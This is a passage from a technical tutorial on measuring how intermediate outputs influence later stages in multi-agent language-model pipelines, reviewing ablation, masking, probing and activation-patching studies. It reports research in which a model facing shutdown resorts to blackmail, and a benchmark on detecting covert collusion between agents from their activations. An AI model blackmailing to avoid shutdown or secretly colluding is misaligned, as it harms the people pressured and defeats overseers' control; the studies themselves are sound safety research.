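Suppose half the ideas that reach stage three succeed 90 percent of the time and the other half succeed 10 percent of the time. The overall success rate is 50 percent, so $\mathrm{Var}(Y) = 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The variance within each group is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Each group's success rate is 0.4 from the mean, so the variance between ideas is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The idea explains $0.16/0.25 = 64$ percent of the variance in $Y$.

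The percentage of variance explained depends on which ideas the pipeline normally produces. If the filter improves and passes on a good idea 95 percent of the time, the success rate rises to 86 percent and the idea explains only about 25 percent of the variance. Replacing a good idea with a bad one would still lower the chance of success by 80 percentage points. An intermediate output that never changes explains no variance, even if the pipeline would fail without it.

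Estimating the two terms separately requires several runs per idea, but most logs contain only one. With $K$ runs per idea, the observed success rates vary partly by chance, which inflates the estimate of the second term by $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M)]/K$ on average. With five runs per idea, the estimate in the example would average 0.178 instead of 0.16 unless the experimenter subtracts the excess.

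Ordinary reruns of a fixed task are enough to measure an idea's influence if the stages exchange only text and make independent random draws. Earlier activations then affect later stages only through the text, so a run that happened to receive an idea behaves like a run in which the experimenter inserted it. This fails if the data mix many tasks. For example, good ideas may be more common for scripts that are easy to speed up, which would make the ideas look more effective than they are.

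### Ranking intermediate outputs by simulated errors

The output that one stage passes to the next often contains many fields, and removing a whole stage cannot show which of them mattered. *CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to test the fields separately in systems where several agents write code together. Its main test case was MetaGPT, which imitates a software team with roles such as product manager. Lyu, Ji and colleagues traced 83 of 100 sampled failures to flawed intermediate outputs, and fixed 78 of those 83 by correcting the outputs by hand.

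CAM divides MetaGPT's intermediate outputs into 12 features in four categories:

- Specification has three features, including the requirement statement and the programming language.
- Analysis has four, such as the breakdown of the program's logic.
- Design has two, the data structures and the implementation approach.
- Dependency has three, such as the required packages.

CAM takes a problem that the system originally solved, replaces one feature with a wrong version, and reruns the system. A language model writes the wrong version, with instructions to make a realistic error that still fits the context. Lyu and colleagues chose this over deletion, which loses information without resembling a plausible mistake, and over random changes, which can produce incoherent text. In a manual check, 99 of 100 replacements were judged coherent and realistic.

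If the final code still passes its tests, CAM tries combinations of two to five features. It looks for minimal combinations, meaning sets whose joint corruption breaks the code when no smaller subset does. Each feature $f$ then receives a responsibility score,

$$FR(f) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\;\sum_{S \in S_p,\; f \in S} \frac{1}{|S|^2},$$

where $P$ is the set of problems and $S_p$ contains the minimal combinations found for problem $p$. A feature that breaks the code alone earns 1 for that combination, and each member of a pair earns one quarter.

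Testing every combination would take thousands of runs per problem, so CAM stops at 100. It also skips some combinations based on which later features changed after an error. If corrupting one set of features altered several others and the code still passed, CAM assumes that corrupting an equally large set of those others would do no harm. This assumption is questionable because a feature can change slightly without being badly wrong, so the search may miss some causes.

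The requirement statement and the data structures ranked in the top five in all 12 combinations of four benchmarks and three models. The rankings agreed well with those of human annotators, with Kendall correlations from 0.76 to 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement). CAM measures how much damage an error would do, but not how often it occurs. For example, the natural language the documents are written in reached the top five in ten of the 12 combinations, but it presumably almost never changes in normal use, so it would explain little of the run-to-run variance.

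Lyu and colleagues then used the rankings to repair failures. In 18 failed problems from each setting, they added detailed interpretations and explanations to the three highest-ranked features. This fixed 73.6 percent of the failures, compared with 27.8 percent for three random features, 36.6 percent for the three earliest and 39.4 percent for the three longest. The gap is much too large to be due to chance. However, adding explanations to the requirement statement could help even when the original statement was sound. The experiment therefore shows that these features are good places to intervene, but not that they caused the failures.

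The rankings can also be used to choose which features to remove. In the best case, with DeepSeek-Coder on the CoderEval benchmark, dropping the four lowest-ranked features cut intermediate tokens by 33.6 percent, and the share of problems solved rose by 5.9 percent relative to the original. The paper's claim of savings "up to 33.6%" comes from this case. On the harder CodeContest problems, dropping four features reduced the share solved by 9 to 18 percent, depending on the model, so a feature that looks dispensable on easy tasks may matter on hard ones.

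### Masking kinds of information

In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) ran five three-agent systems on 4,133 problems in mathematics, question answering and code, using two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. A language model labelled each span of the agents' messages by the kind of information it contained: an answer, reasoning, verification, a reference to another agent's message, or a statement that the answer had not changed. Chun and Ahmed then replaced all spans of one kind with a mask marker before other agents could read them.

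Because masking any text damages a message, Chun and Ahmed also masked random spans of the same average length as a control. With the code-tuned model, this changed accuracy by less than 1.2 points in every system and subject, so gaps in the text do not by themselves explain the larger effects.

Those effects varied in direction. In mathematics, masking intermediate answers improved the two systems in which agents respond in sequence, perhaps because later agents stopped copying early mistakes. Masking reasoning hurt the sequential system with assigned roles. The paper's table shows a significant gain in mathematics from masking reasoning in the sequential system without roles when it used the instruction-tuned model, although the paper says that removing reasoning "consistently degrades performance". Masking references sharply reduced accuracy in one voting system and raised it in one sequential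 system.

The sizes of the changes in that table are hard to trust. For the code-tuned model on code problems, one baseline accuracy is 34.88 percent, and the reported change from masking "unchanged" statements is +70.42. If that change were in percentage points, accuracy would rise to 105 percent. The masked statements also occurred in fewer than 1 percent of that system's responses. The figures may be relative changes, or may cover only the problems that contained such statements. The effects appear much smaller overall on another measure in the paper, the share of samples where masking turned a correct result into a wrong one. That share was highest for reasoning, at 5.7 percent.

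Chun and Ahmed also tried the reverse of masking, requiring agents to include reasoning, verification and a reference to any earlier messages, with up to three retries if something was missing. This recovered up to 86 percent of the cases that had failed only after masking, but the unmasked systems had already solved those cases, so the figure is not evidence of an improvement. Among problems that had failed both with and without masking, recovery ranged from 1 to 62 percent. Some of that recovery may come from the extra attempts. A control with the same number of retries but no required content could measure their effect.

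### Redundant sources, unnatural replacements and ideas found unaided

An ablation can find no effect because another source supplies the same information. Suppose the sales script contains an old comment saying that it should not parse the files three times. If either the comment or stage two's sentence is enough to prompt caching, the success rate might be 60 percent with either or both and 40 percent with neither. Removing one source at a time would show no effect, but removing both would lower the success rate by 20 points, and each source's Shapley value would be 10 points. Testing for redundancy therefore requires removing sources jointly. In CAM, 78.8 percent of the minimal combinations that included the programming language also included at least one other feature, so tests of single features would have missed most of them.

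A replacement can also fail because the receiving model treats it as odd. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using a scenario in which a model learns from company emails that it faces shutdown and often resorts to blackmail. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hesitate. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts had almost no effect. Sentences the model produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The model often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit its reasoning.

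The problem is probably milder at a hand-off, where stage three reads the idea as part of its prompt and a handwritten sentence is not unusual. It is still safest to take replacements from reruns of the stage that normally writes them. If stage two chooses caching nine times out of ten, ten reruns will produce one alternative on average. If the experimenter has to write a replacement by hand, they can also test a handwritten paraphrase of the original idea. If the paraphrase changes the result, the wording itself has an effect.

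Stage three may still write a cache when the sentence suggesting it is removed. Suppose it does so in every run that includes the sentence and in 70 percent of runs that include no idea, and that scripts succeed 80 percent of the time with a cache and 30 percent without one. Removing the sentence then lowers the success rate from 80 to $0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 30 = 65$ percent. The sentence raises the success rate by 15 points, while caching itself raises it by 50. Someone who mistook the first figure for the second would conclude that caching hardly matters. The control is to run stage three many times without an idea and count how often the code contains a cache.

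Macar and colleagues found the same problem within single reasoning traces, where a model often restated a sentence that had been removed. They resampled until the content no longer reappeared, and measured the sentence's resilience by the number of attempts this took. They then compared the outcomes of traces in which the content never reappeared with the outcomes of the original traces. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while sentences that formed a plan had larger effects.

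In the running example, this comparison would keep only the runs in which stage three did not suggest caching, and those runs may differ in other ways. For example, stage three may miss the repeated parsing when it analyzes the script poorly. The poor analysis could also make the code worse, and the comparison would then exaggerate the value of caching. Telling stage three not to use a cache avoids this selection but adds an instruction that the original prompt did not have.

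To test more directly whether stage three follows the sentence, the experimenter can replace "cache the parsed records" with a competing idea, "use several cores", and read the resulting code. If nearly every program then uses several cores and has no cache, the sentence can determine the approach, even if stage three would usually have chosen caching without it. This doesn't show whether stage three relied on the script or the sentence in an original run, where both favoured caching.

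## Probing activations for what earlier stages supplied

A researcher can look in stage three's activations for evidence of whether it relied on the script or the sentence. The method that needs the least compute is training a probe, which only requires recording vectors that the model computes anyway.

### Training a probe on the implementing stage

Suppose a researcher collects 200 slow scripts and runs stage three twice on each, once with "cache the parsed records" and once with "use several cores". Every script has to appear with both ideas because, if stage two picked the idea, some kinds of script would nearly always be paired with caching, and a classifier could succeed by recognising the script. The training then has five steps.

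1. Choose a token. Only the sentence itself and the tokens after it can carry information about the idea. The last token of the prompt is a good choice because the model has then read everything and written no code.
2. Choose a layer, and record the residual stream vector $x$ at that layer and token in every run.
3. Label each run, with $y = 1$ for caching and $y = 0$ for several cores.
4. Fit a logistic classifier to the runs from 150 of the scripts.
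5. Test it on the other 50 scripts. Both runs of a script must fall on the same side of the split, or the test will contain scripts the classifier has already met.

The classifier rescales each coordinate using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the training runs, then turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad p(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top \hat{x} + b)}}.$$

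Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where the last term penalises large weights. Success on the training runs means little. An activation in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has 3,584 coordinates, so a linear classifier can almost always separate 300 training runs perfectly, whatever their labels.

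This probe would probably score close to 100 percent on the test scripts, but so would a program that searches the prompt for the word "cache". The probe is more useful for finding which layers and tokens the idea can be read from. In pipelines that pass hidden states instead of text, it may also be the only way to check whether a later stage had access to the idea.

A probe for the rejected ideas can test for leaks. If it predicts those ideas better than an equally well-trained classifier that reads the prompt, the researcher should check for a reused cache.

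A second probe could predict whether stage three will follow the sentence, with labels taken from the finished code. Suppose stage three follows "use several cores" in 70 percent of runs. Always predicting "follows" is then right 70 percent of the time. If the rate is 70 percent for every script, no probe at the last prompt token can do better, because later random draws determine which runs follow the sentence. If the rate is 95 percent for two thirds of the scripts and 20 percent for the others, an ideal probe would reach 90 percent accuracy.

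An ideal reader of the prompt would also reach 90 percent. For a fixed model, the activations at the last prompt token are a function of the prompt, so they cannot contain information the prompt lacks. They can only make the prompt's information easier to extract.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, used probes to find the step at which a multi-agent run went wrong. They probed a model that took no part in the run and only read the transcript afterwards, like an extra stage whose prompt contains every other stage's output.

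The transcripts came from Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures in 127 systems introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). In this benchmark, an error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. The correct answer for each transcript is the earliest decisive error. Three experts labelled these errors by reading the logs, which took about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their first annotations. In 2025 the best method found the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the exact step in 14.2 percent.

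Zheng and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. As baselines, they prompted each model in three ways: with the whole transcript at once, with one step at a time, and with a request to name the agent first and then the step. For the probes, they recorded the activation at the last token of every step, after the attention part and after the feed-forward part of each layer. They labeled the failing step 1 and all others 0. Because failing steps are rare, training weighted each one by the ratio of other steps to failing steps. At test time, the probe scored every step in a transcript and picked the one with the highest score.

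The table shows how often each method found the exact step, in percent. "Grafting" is an intervention described below.

| Model | Short transcripts: best prompt | Probe | Grafting | Long transcripts: best prompt | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.81 | 36.51 | 38.10 | 10.71 | 25.00 | 28.57 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 20.63 | 44.44 | 33.33 | 17.86 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| Qwen 7B | 14.29 | 47.62 | 30.16 | 7.14 | 28.57 | 10.71 |
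| Llama 1B | 20.63 | 36.51 | 34.92 | 3.57 | 21.43 | 21.43 |
| Llama 3B | 22.22 | 46.03 | 34.92 | 7.14 | 28.57 | 25.00 |
| Gemma 1B | 14.29 | 42.86 | 23.81 | 3.57 | 17.86 | 21.43 |
| Gemma 4B | 11.11 | 44.44 | 22.22 | 7.14 | 21.43 | 17.86 |

Random guessing would score roughly 11 percent on the short transcripts, which average nine steps, and 3 percent on the long ones, which average 29. The best prompt for Qwen 7B barely beats guessing on the short transcripts. The probes beat the best prompt in all 14 comparisons.

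Judging by the percentages, the test sets held about 63 short and 28 long transcripts. If so, Qwen 7B's probe found 30 of the 63 steps in the short transcripts, and its best prompt found 9. A rough 95 percent interval for the 33-point difference runs from 18 to 48 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On the long transcripts, the probe found 8 of 28 and the prompt found 2, which gives a p-value of about 0.08 on Fisher's exact test.

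### Do the models know more than they say?

Zheng and colleagues found that a classifier trained on labelled activations finds the failing step more often than an untrained prompt does. They conclude that the models encode the step but do not report it, a "knows-but-won't-say gap", which is a stronger claim than their results support.

The labels may explain much of the difference. The probe could learn from them what the three annotators tended to mark, what wording their chosen steps shared and where in a transcript those steps usually fell. The prompted model had no labelled examples. It would be fairer to compare the probe with the same prompted model fine-tuned on those labels, or with a simple text classifier trained on them.

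Choosing the layer could also inflate the results. Qwen 7B has 28 layers and therefore 56 places to read from, and the paper doesn't explain how it chose the one used for each published figure. If the probes at all these places had a true accuracy of 35 percent and their errors were independent, the best would score about 49 percent on 63 transcripts. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation would be smaller, but choosing on the test set would still raise the probe's reported accuracy.

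Larger models also do well with prompting alone. GPT-5.6 Terra found 52.38 percent of the steps in the short transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 39.29 percent in the long ones. The best small-model probes reached 47.62 and 28.57 percent. Each lead amounts to about three transcripts, so the ranking is uncertain. Someone who only wants to locate errors may still prefer prompting a larger model, because it requires no labels or access to activations.

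The study reports no baseline that uses only step position. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, show why one is needed. On their own collection of customer-service runs, a rule that always names the last step is right 67 to 96 percent of the time without reading anything. Most of those failures are cases where the agent gave up, and the labelling convention places the error at the point of giving up. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. They recommend reporting the positional lift,

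$$L = \mathrm{Acc}(f) - A_{\text{pos}},$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(f)$ is the method's accuracy and $A_{\text{pos}}$ is the accuracy of the best rule among always naming the first, middle or last step. To avoid favouring the rule by luck, they choose it on one half of the runs and score it on the other. Several published systems still show a positive lift on other data. The same calculation for Zheng and colleagues' probes would need only the labelled steps and the probes' predictions. Until someone does it, part of their 47.62 percent may come from knowing where errors usually fall.

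In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) ran several of the missing comparisons on a different benchmark, AFTraj. Of its 163 test failures, 108 contain an error that the benchmark's developers injected and 55 arose naturally. They trained a linear probe on activations from Qwen3-8B and a word-count classifier on the text of the current turn alone, using the same 1,264 transcripts for both.

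| Method | Injected errors | Natural errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| Word-count classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

A rule that always named the fourth turn scored 25.8 percent, so position explains only part of the probe's result here. Labels and the wording of single turns were enough to match GPT-4.1 overall. The probe scores about 12 points higher than the word-count classifier, but its activations also reflect all the earlier turns. On natural errors, the probe scores well below both prompted models.

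That drop matters for Who&When, whose failures are also natural. The cause of the drop is unclear because most of AFTraj's natural errors come from agentic tasks and all of its coding errors are injected. Among the 68 agentic failures, the probe's accuracy on injected and natural errors differed by 8.5 points, and the interval for that difference included zero.

The evidence that activations can add useful information is stronger for detecting failed runs than for locating errors. Naagarajan and Streif averaged the activations from successful runs and scored each new run by its most unusual step, which requires no examples of failure. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance. The activations reached 0.787, transcript length 0.640 and a text-embedding method 0.551. In an earlier set of runs,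 where GPT-4o played the customer, the text method reached 0.805 and the activations 0.781, so the text method's weak result was partly due to which model wrote the customer's messages. For failures with no tool errors, the activations' AUROC fell to 0.624.

### Grafting the answer into the output

Zheng and colleagues also tried to get the models to output what their activations seemed to encode. Their method, grafting, works on attention heads. Each layer has several heads, each with its own weights over earlier tokens.

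The researchers first looked for "locator" heads. They recorded which step in the transcript each head attended to most when the model was about to answer, and kept up to five heads whose top step most often matched the labels in the training data. They then identified up to five "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number that the model would otherwise give.

During a test run, the locators vote and the most common choice becomes the target step $\hat{t}$. Let $r(\hat{t})$ be the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of that step's number relative to the other candidates. For writer head $i$, the matrix $W_O^{(i)}$ converts the head's output $z_i$ into what it adds to the residual stream. The graft changes that output to

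$$z_i + \beta\,\frac{\lVert z_{\text{last}}\rVert}{\lVert v_i\rVert}\,v_i, \qquad v_i = W_O^{(i)\top} r(\hat{t}),$$

where $z_{\text{last}}$ is the combined output of all the heads in that layer at the final token, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the change.

Grafting found the exact step more often than the best prompt in all 14 comparisons. It identified the right agent less often in three of them, most clearly for Qwen 7B on the long transcripts, where its agent accuracy was 32.14 percent, compared with 64.29 percent for the best prompt.

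The method needs no labels at test time, but it uses them to choose the locators. If annotators often marked the first step, a head that always attends most to that step would also qualify as a locator, so the missing position baseline matters here too.

Even a clear gain would not show that the model had the answer and failed to pass it on. The software works out which number the votes favour and pushes the output towards it. Doing the same with a word-count classifier's answer would probably raise the model's accuracy too. Grafting shows that the selected heads' votes are more accurate than the model's own answers and that the writer heads can change the answer, but not that the writers normally use the locators' information.

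### Combining probes from several agents

A transcript reader needs one set of activations, but influence in a pipeline may leave traces in several stages. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) presents NARCBench, a benchmark for detecting secret cooperation from the activations of a whole group of agents. Four agents running the same model deliberate and vote. In half the runs, two of them have privately agreed to steer the outcome.

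The researchers train one linear probe to tell colluding agents from honest ones and apply it to each agent. They then combine the evidence in five ways. Some use only the four scores. If $s_{[1]}$ to $s_{[4]}$ are the scores in descending order, for example, the simplest rule takes the maximum $s_{[1]}$, and another computes

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{[1]}+s_{[2]}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{[3]}+s_{[4]}),$$

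which is large when two agents stand apart from the others. A third rule feeds several summary statistics of the scores to a small classifier. The remaining two use the full activations, either joining the four vectors for a further classifier or measuring how similar they are.

The best method for each of the four models had an AUROC of 1.00 on committee scenarios from subject areas left out of training. On six new kinds of task, the best method's overall AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.93 depending on the model. On a card game in which agents signalled covertly, it was 0.99 or 1.00 for every model. No method was best throughout. In the test Rose and colleagues report, the best method caught only 38 percent of the collusive runs on the six new kinds of task when the false alarm rate was held to 1 percent, which limits its practical use despite the high averages.

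The labels are also confounded, because colluding agents received instructions and private messages that honest agents did not. A probe could therefore detect what an agent had been told, which is access in the sense used earlier, rather than what it was going to do. The researchers trained a null probe on a random split of the honest agents, and it scored near chance, so incidental differences between agents are an unlikely explanation. This check doesn't address the difference in instructions, because no honest agent was told to collude. The new tasks are a better test, but their colluding agents were also told to collude.

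Rose and colleagues therefore applied the probes to runs in which nobody had told the agents to collude. Two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a fault prevented them from checking it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent's behaviour counted as collusive. The five methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73. Some of those approvals may have been poor judgement rather than collusion, which would also lower the scores. Still, one would expect this drop if the probes relied partly on instructions to collude.

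### How a direction can change its meaning

A probe that works on one prompt may give the wrong answer on another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with Gemma 3, mainly the 27-billion-parameter version. They trained a probe to tell factual from non-factual answers to general yes/no questions, then applied it to new questions at different points in a conversation.

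For each question $q$ in a set $Q$, let $\phi(q,a^+)$ be the probe's score for the factual answer and $\phi(q,a^-)$ its score for the other one. The researchers tracked the margin

$$\sum_{q \in Q}\big[\phi(q,a^+) - \phi(q,a^-)\big],$$

which becomes negative when the probe tends to rate the false answers as more factual.

The margin became negative when the prompt included "today is opposite day" and two reversed answers as examples. The probe might have been tracking only which answer the prompt called for, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to its training data. The new probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model's side of the dialogue contained increasingly strange claims about the spiritual power of chakras. The margin for questions about chakras reversed, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's accuracy on the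 chakra questions also fell from 77.8 percent to zero.

Lampinen and colleagues found a similar effect when they inserted dialogues from other sources as if Gemma had taken part. This is relevant to pipelines, where a stage often reads text that another model wrote. The effect was much weaker when the model's earlier reply was clearly a fictional story, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. A list of ideas in a prompt differs from these dialogues because the model doesn't usually treat it as its own past speech.

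The researchers also changed the activations before an answer by pushing them along a direction trained to separate questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no". With no earlier conversation, this made "yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation, the same push made "no" more likely on chakra questions. In a conversation about consciousness, it still made "yes" more likely. A probe for "caching" trained on short prompts should therefore be tested again if stage three's real prompt also includes, for example, a long record of failed attempts.

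### Narrowing the gap between decodable and used

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Suppose, as a simplification, that the rest of the model depends on an activation $h$ only through $Rh$, where $R$ is a matrix that discards some directions, and that a linear probe computes the score $w^\top h$. If a change $\Delta$ satisfies $R\Delta = 0$ but $w^\top\Delta \neq 0$, adding it to $h$ changes the probe's score but not the model's output. Training a probe to predict a label does not discourage it from using such directions.

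Shuffled labels test whether the training procedure can produce a good score by itself. The researcher assigns the labels "caching" and "several cores" at random, trains again and tests on unseen scripts whose labels are also random. Accuracy should fall to about 50 percent. If it stays well above that, the cause is probably the split or the choice of layer. For failure attribution, the researcher can instead give each transcript the error position of another transcript of the same length. This keeps the usual positions of errors but breaks their link to the content, so any remaining success comes from position.

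Testing on new prompts shows whether the probe has learned more than a phrase. The researcher can replace "cache the parsed records" with "keep the parsed rows in memory", use scripts from a different field, or move the sentence to another part of the prompt. Classifiers that count words should be tested the same way. Xu and Gao ran a similar test on a set of transcripts in which the agent's written reasoning stopped at the injected error. Models fine-tuned on labels from these transcripts found 99.7 to 100 percent of the errors, but lost 31 to 99 points when relevant reasoning was added after the error. Models that had not been fine-tuned lost at most 9 points on the same transcripts.

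Both controls concern what a probe has learned. To find out whether stage three uses the information, the researcher has to change the activation and see what code that stage writes. They could move the activation along $w$, away from caching and towards several cores, and compare the effect with that of an equally large move in a random direction. If only the move along $w$ changes the approach in the code, that direction can influence the output.

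A large enough change to an activation may still create an influence that is absent from ordinary runs, because it can produce activations that no real prompt would. Keeping the change within the range seen between real runs reduces this risk. The most direct way is to take the replacement activation from a run in which stage three received the other idea.

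## Patching activations in the stage that receives an intermediate output

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of stage three with the corresponding activation from a second run, whose prompt differs only in the idea. If the output moves towards the second run's output, the activation can carry the idea's influence.

### The three runs and the recovery score

Suppose stage three receives the sales script with either "cache the parsed records" or "parallelise the file parsing". To make the decision easy to measure, the researcher starts the model's reply with "The best change is to" in both cases and records the probability that the next token is "cache". The numbers below are invented.

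1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt with the caching idea. The researcher stores the activations. The probability of "cache" is 0.80.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the prompt with the parallelising idea, and the probability is 0.10. "Corrupted" is only a label here, since neither idea is wrong.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but software overwrites the activation at one layer and token with the stored one from the clean run. The later layers compute from the replacement, and the probability is 0.59.

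The recovery score places the patched result on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0.59-0.10}{0.80-0.10} = 0.70.$$

This activation restores 70 percent of the difference between the two ideas. The researcher repeats the third run for every layer and token of interest and plots the scores as a map. With 32 layers and 500 tokens, that takes 16,000 patched runs for one pair of prompts, so researchers often use gradient approximations instead.

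Some parts of the map are known in advance. Patching tokens before the idea changes nothing, because activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens and are therefore the same in both runs. Patching all the changed tokens before the first layer has the same effect as a black-box edit that replaces the idea in the sentence, so the score there is exactly 1. The score is also exactly 1 for the final vector at the last token, because the model computes the next token's probabilities from that vector alone. Between these extremes, patching shows which tokens carry the idea through the middle layers and at which layer it reaches the last token.

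### Choosing the prompts and the measurement

Every patched token needs a counterpart in the other prompt. If one idea is four tokens long and the other is six, the later tokens are shifted by two positions. The researcher can pick wordings with equal token counts, or patch only positions that clearly correspond, such as the last token. Models split text into tokens differently, so two ideas may have equal token counts in one model but not in another.

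How the prompt is corrupted also affects the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two methods. The first adds random noise to the vectors that represent the key words at the model's input. The second swaps those words for similar ones of equal length, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in".

On factual prompts like these, the noise method produced a peak in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL that was two to five times as high as the peak from swapping words. On another task, the two methods identified different attention heads. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text would not produce, and they recommend swapping words. In stage three, adding noise to the idea tests whether the stage needs a readable idea at all, while swapping in a competing idea tests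 what makes it choose caching over parallelising.

Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between two tokens' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Measuring probabilities instead can miss components that make an answer less likely. Suppose "cache" has probability $p$ and "parallelise" has the rest, so that the logit difference is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It is 1.39 in the clean run, where $p$ is 0.80, and −2.20 in the corrupted run, where $p$ is 0.10. If patching an activation into the corrupted run lowers $p$ to 0.02, the recovery score is −0.11 when computed from probabilities but −0.47 when computed from logit differences.

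Either score becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted results are close. If they differ by 0.02, a patch that changes the result by only 0.01 counts as 50 percent recovery.

One token is also a poor proxy for a whole program. The researcher could instead let the patched model write the full program and then time its execution, which would measure the result the pipeline is meant to improve. This requires many more runs because sampling adds variation. The patching experiments described below all use shorter outputs.

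### Comments that contradict the code

Stage three reads a program together with a sentence about what to do with it, and the two may conflict. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar situation with 45 sets of short Python functions. Each set has three versions. In the first, the names and comments match the code. In the second, a word is misleading, such as "odd" where the code tests for even numbers. In the third, the words stay the same and the code changes. The researchers matched the token counts of the changed parts in all four of their models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

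The models' accuracy at predicting each function's output fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points when the words and code disagreed. Many of the wrong answers matched the misleading words. But the researchers kept only examples that caused a conflict in at least one of the models, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary code with outdated comments.

They then patched every token from the first difference onwards, at every layer and in both directions. They computed the score from the logits of the two candidate answers. As a check, they excluded pairs whose unpatched scores differed by less than 0.10 logits. They call tokens between the change and the end of the prompt "carrier tokens" if patching them recovered at least 30 percent of the score difference.

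| Patched position | Typical layer of best recovery | Median best recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed words or code | 2 | 1.01 |
| Carrier tokens | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The scores near 1 in the first and last rows are close to what the method guarantees, so the new information is in the middle row. In one example, the misleading version had "odd" in place of "even", and patching the token "0" in the code's test for even numbers could recover the effect of that change. Half of the 720 comparisons had at most one carrier token, although the mean was 3.67. The median recovery of 0.52 is somewhat inflated, because tokens below 30 percent recovery don't count as carriers and each carrier is scored at its best layer.

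If stage three works in a similar way, information about "cache" might pass through a few tokens of the script, perhaps those that parse the files, before reaching the last token. This is possible only if the script comes after the idea in the prompt. Otherwise, the model processes the script before the idea, so the information must pass through other tokens.

Abdelsalam and colleagues also had the models write three unit tests for each function. They then patched the model just before it filled in an expected value, after text such as "assert compute(4) ==". Some of the carriers were now in the test the model had already written. Recovery for these peaked around layers 11 to 13, slightly later than for the carriers in the prompt.

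Patching is harder to interpret in long programs because the model's earlier code influences its later code. Once stage three has written a line that creates a cache, that line can lead the model to continue with caching. Patching the idea after that may have little effect, even if the idea caused the line. To measure the idea's own influence, the researcher should patch before the model writes anything that commits it to an approach.

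### Answers from other models in the prompt

*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) studied what happens when a model receives wrong answers from other models. It used 400 multiple-choice humanities questions for which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8 when prompted with only the question. Three other models each wrote a short argument for the same wrong answer. Llama's prompt included these arguments, followed by a statement that all three models agreed. It ended with "The correct answer is (" so that the next token would be a letter.

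Each part of a conversation with a chat model has a role that shows whether it came from the user, the model itself (the "assistant") or a tool. Kumarappan and Mujoo presented the arguments in each role. They also tested a version in which one of the three models argued for the correct answer.

| Role of the messages | Flip rate, all three wrong | Flip rate, one of three correct |
|---|---|---|
| User | 75.75% | 5.25% |
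| Assistant | 97.75% | 24.50% |
| Tool | 98.00% | 44.25% |

Pipeline builders have to choose a role for each intermediate output, and here that choice alone changed the flip rate by 22 points. When the arguments appeared in a user message without model names or the statement of agreement, the flip rate was 35.75 percent. Adding the statement raised it to 81 percent. A sentence that the software adds at a hand-off can therefore affect the result as much as the text that the earlier stages wrote.

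Under the user role, a dissenting message that stated the correct answer without arguing for it still lowered the flip rate to 13.25 percent.

Kumarappan and Mujoo calculated the flip rates from activations, not by counting wrong letters. They fitted a classifier to activations at layer 25 from runs without any messages, and counted a flip when the activation was closer to the average for the wrong answer than to the average for the correct one. The flip rate can depend heavily on how they fitted the classifier. In a variant without the final phrase, and with four other models, fitting it on 400 questions gave a flip rate of 68 percent when all four were wrong and 8.25 percent when all four were right. Fitting it on 2,000 questions gave 49.25 and 38.50 percent. They attribute the change to a mismatch between the larger set of questions and the ones they tested.

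An audit by another language model suggested that roughly one in five arguments in the messages accidentally supported the correct answer. Excluding every question with such an argument raised the flip rate under the user role to 85.23 percent.

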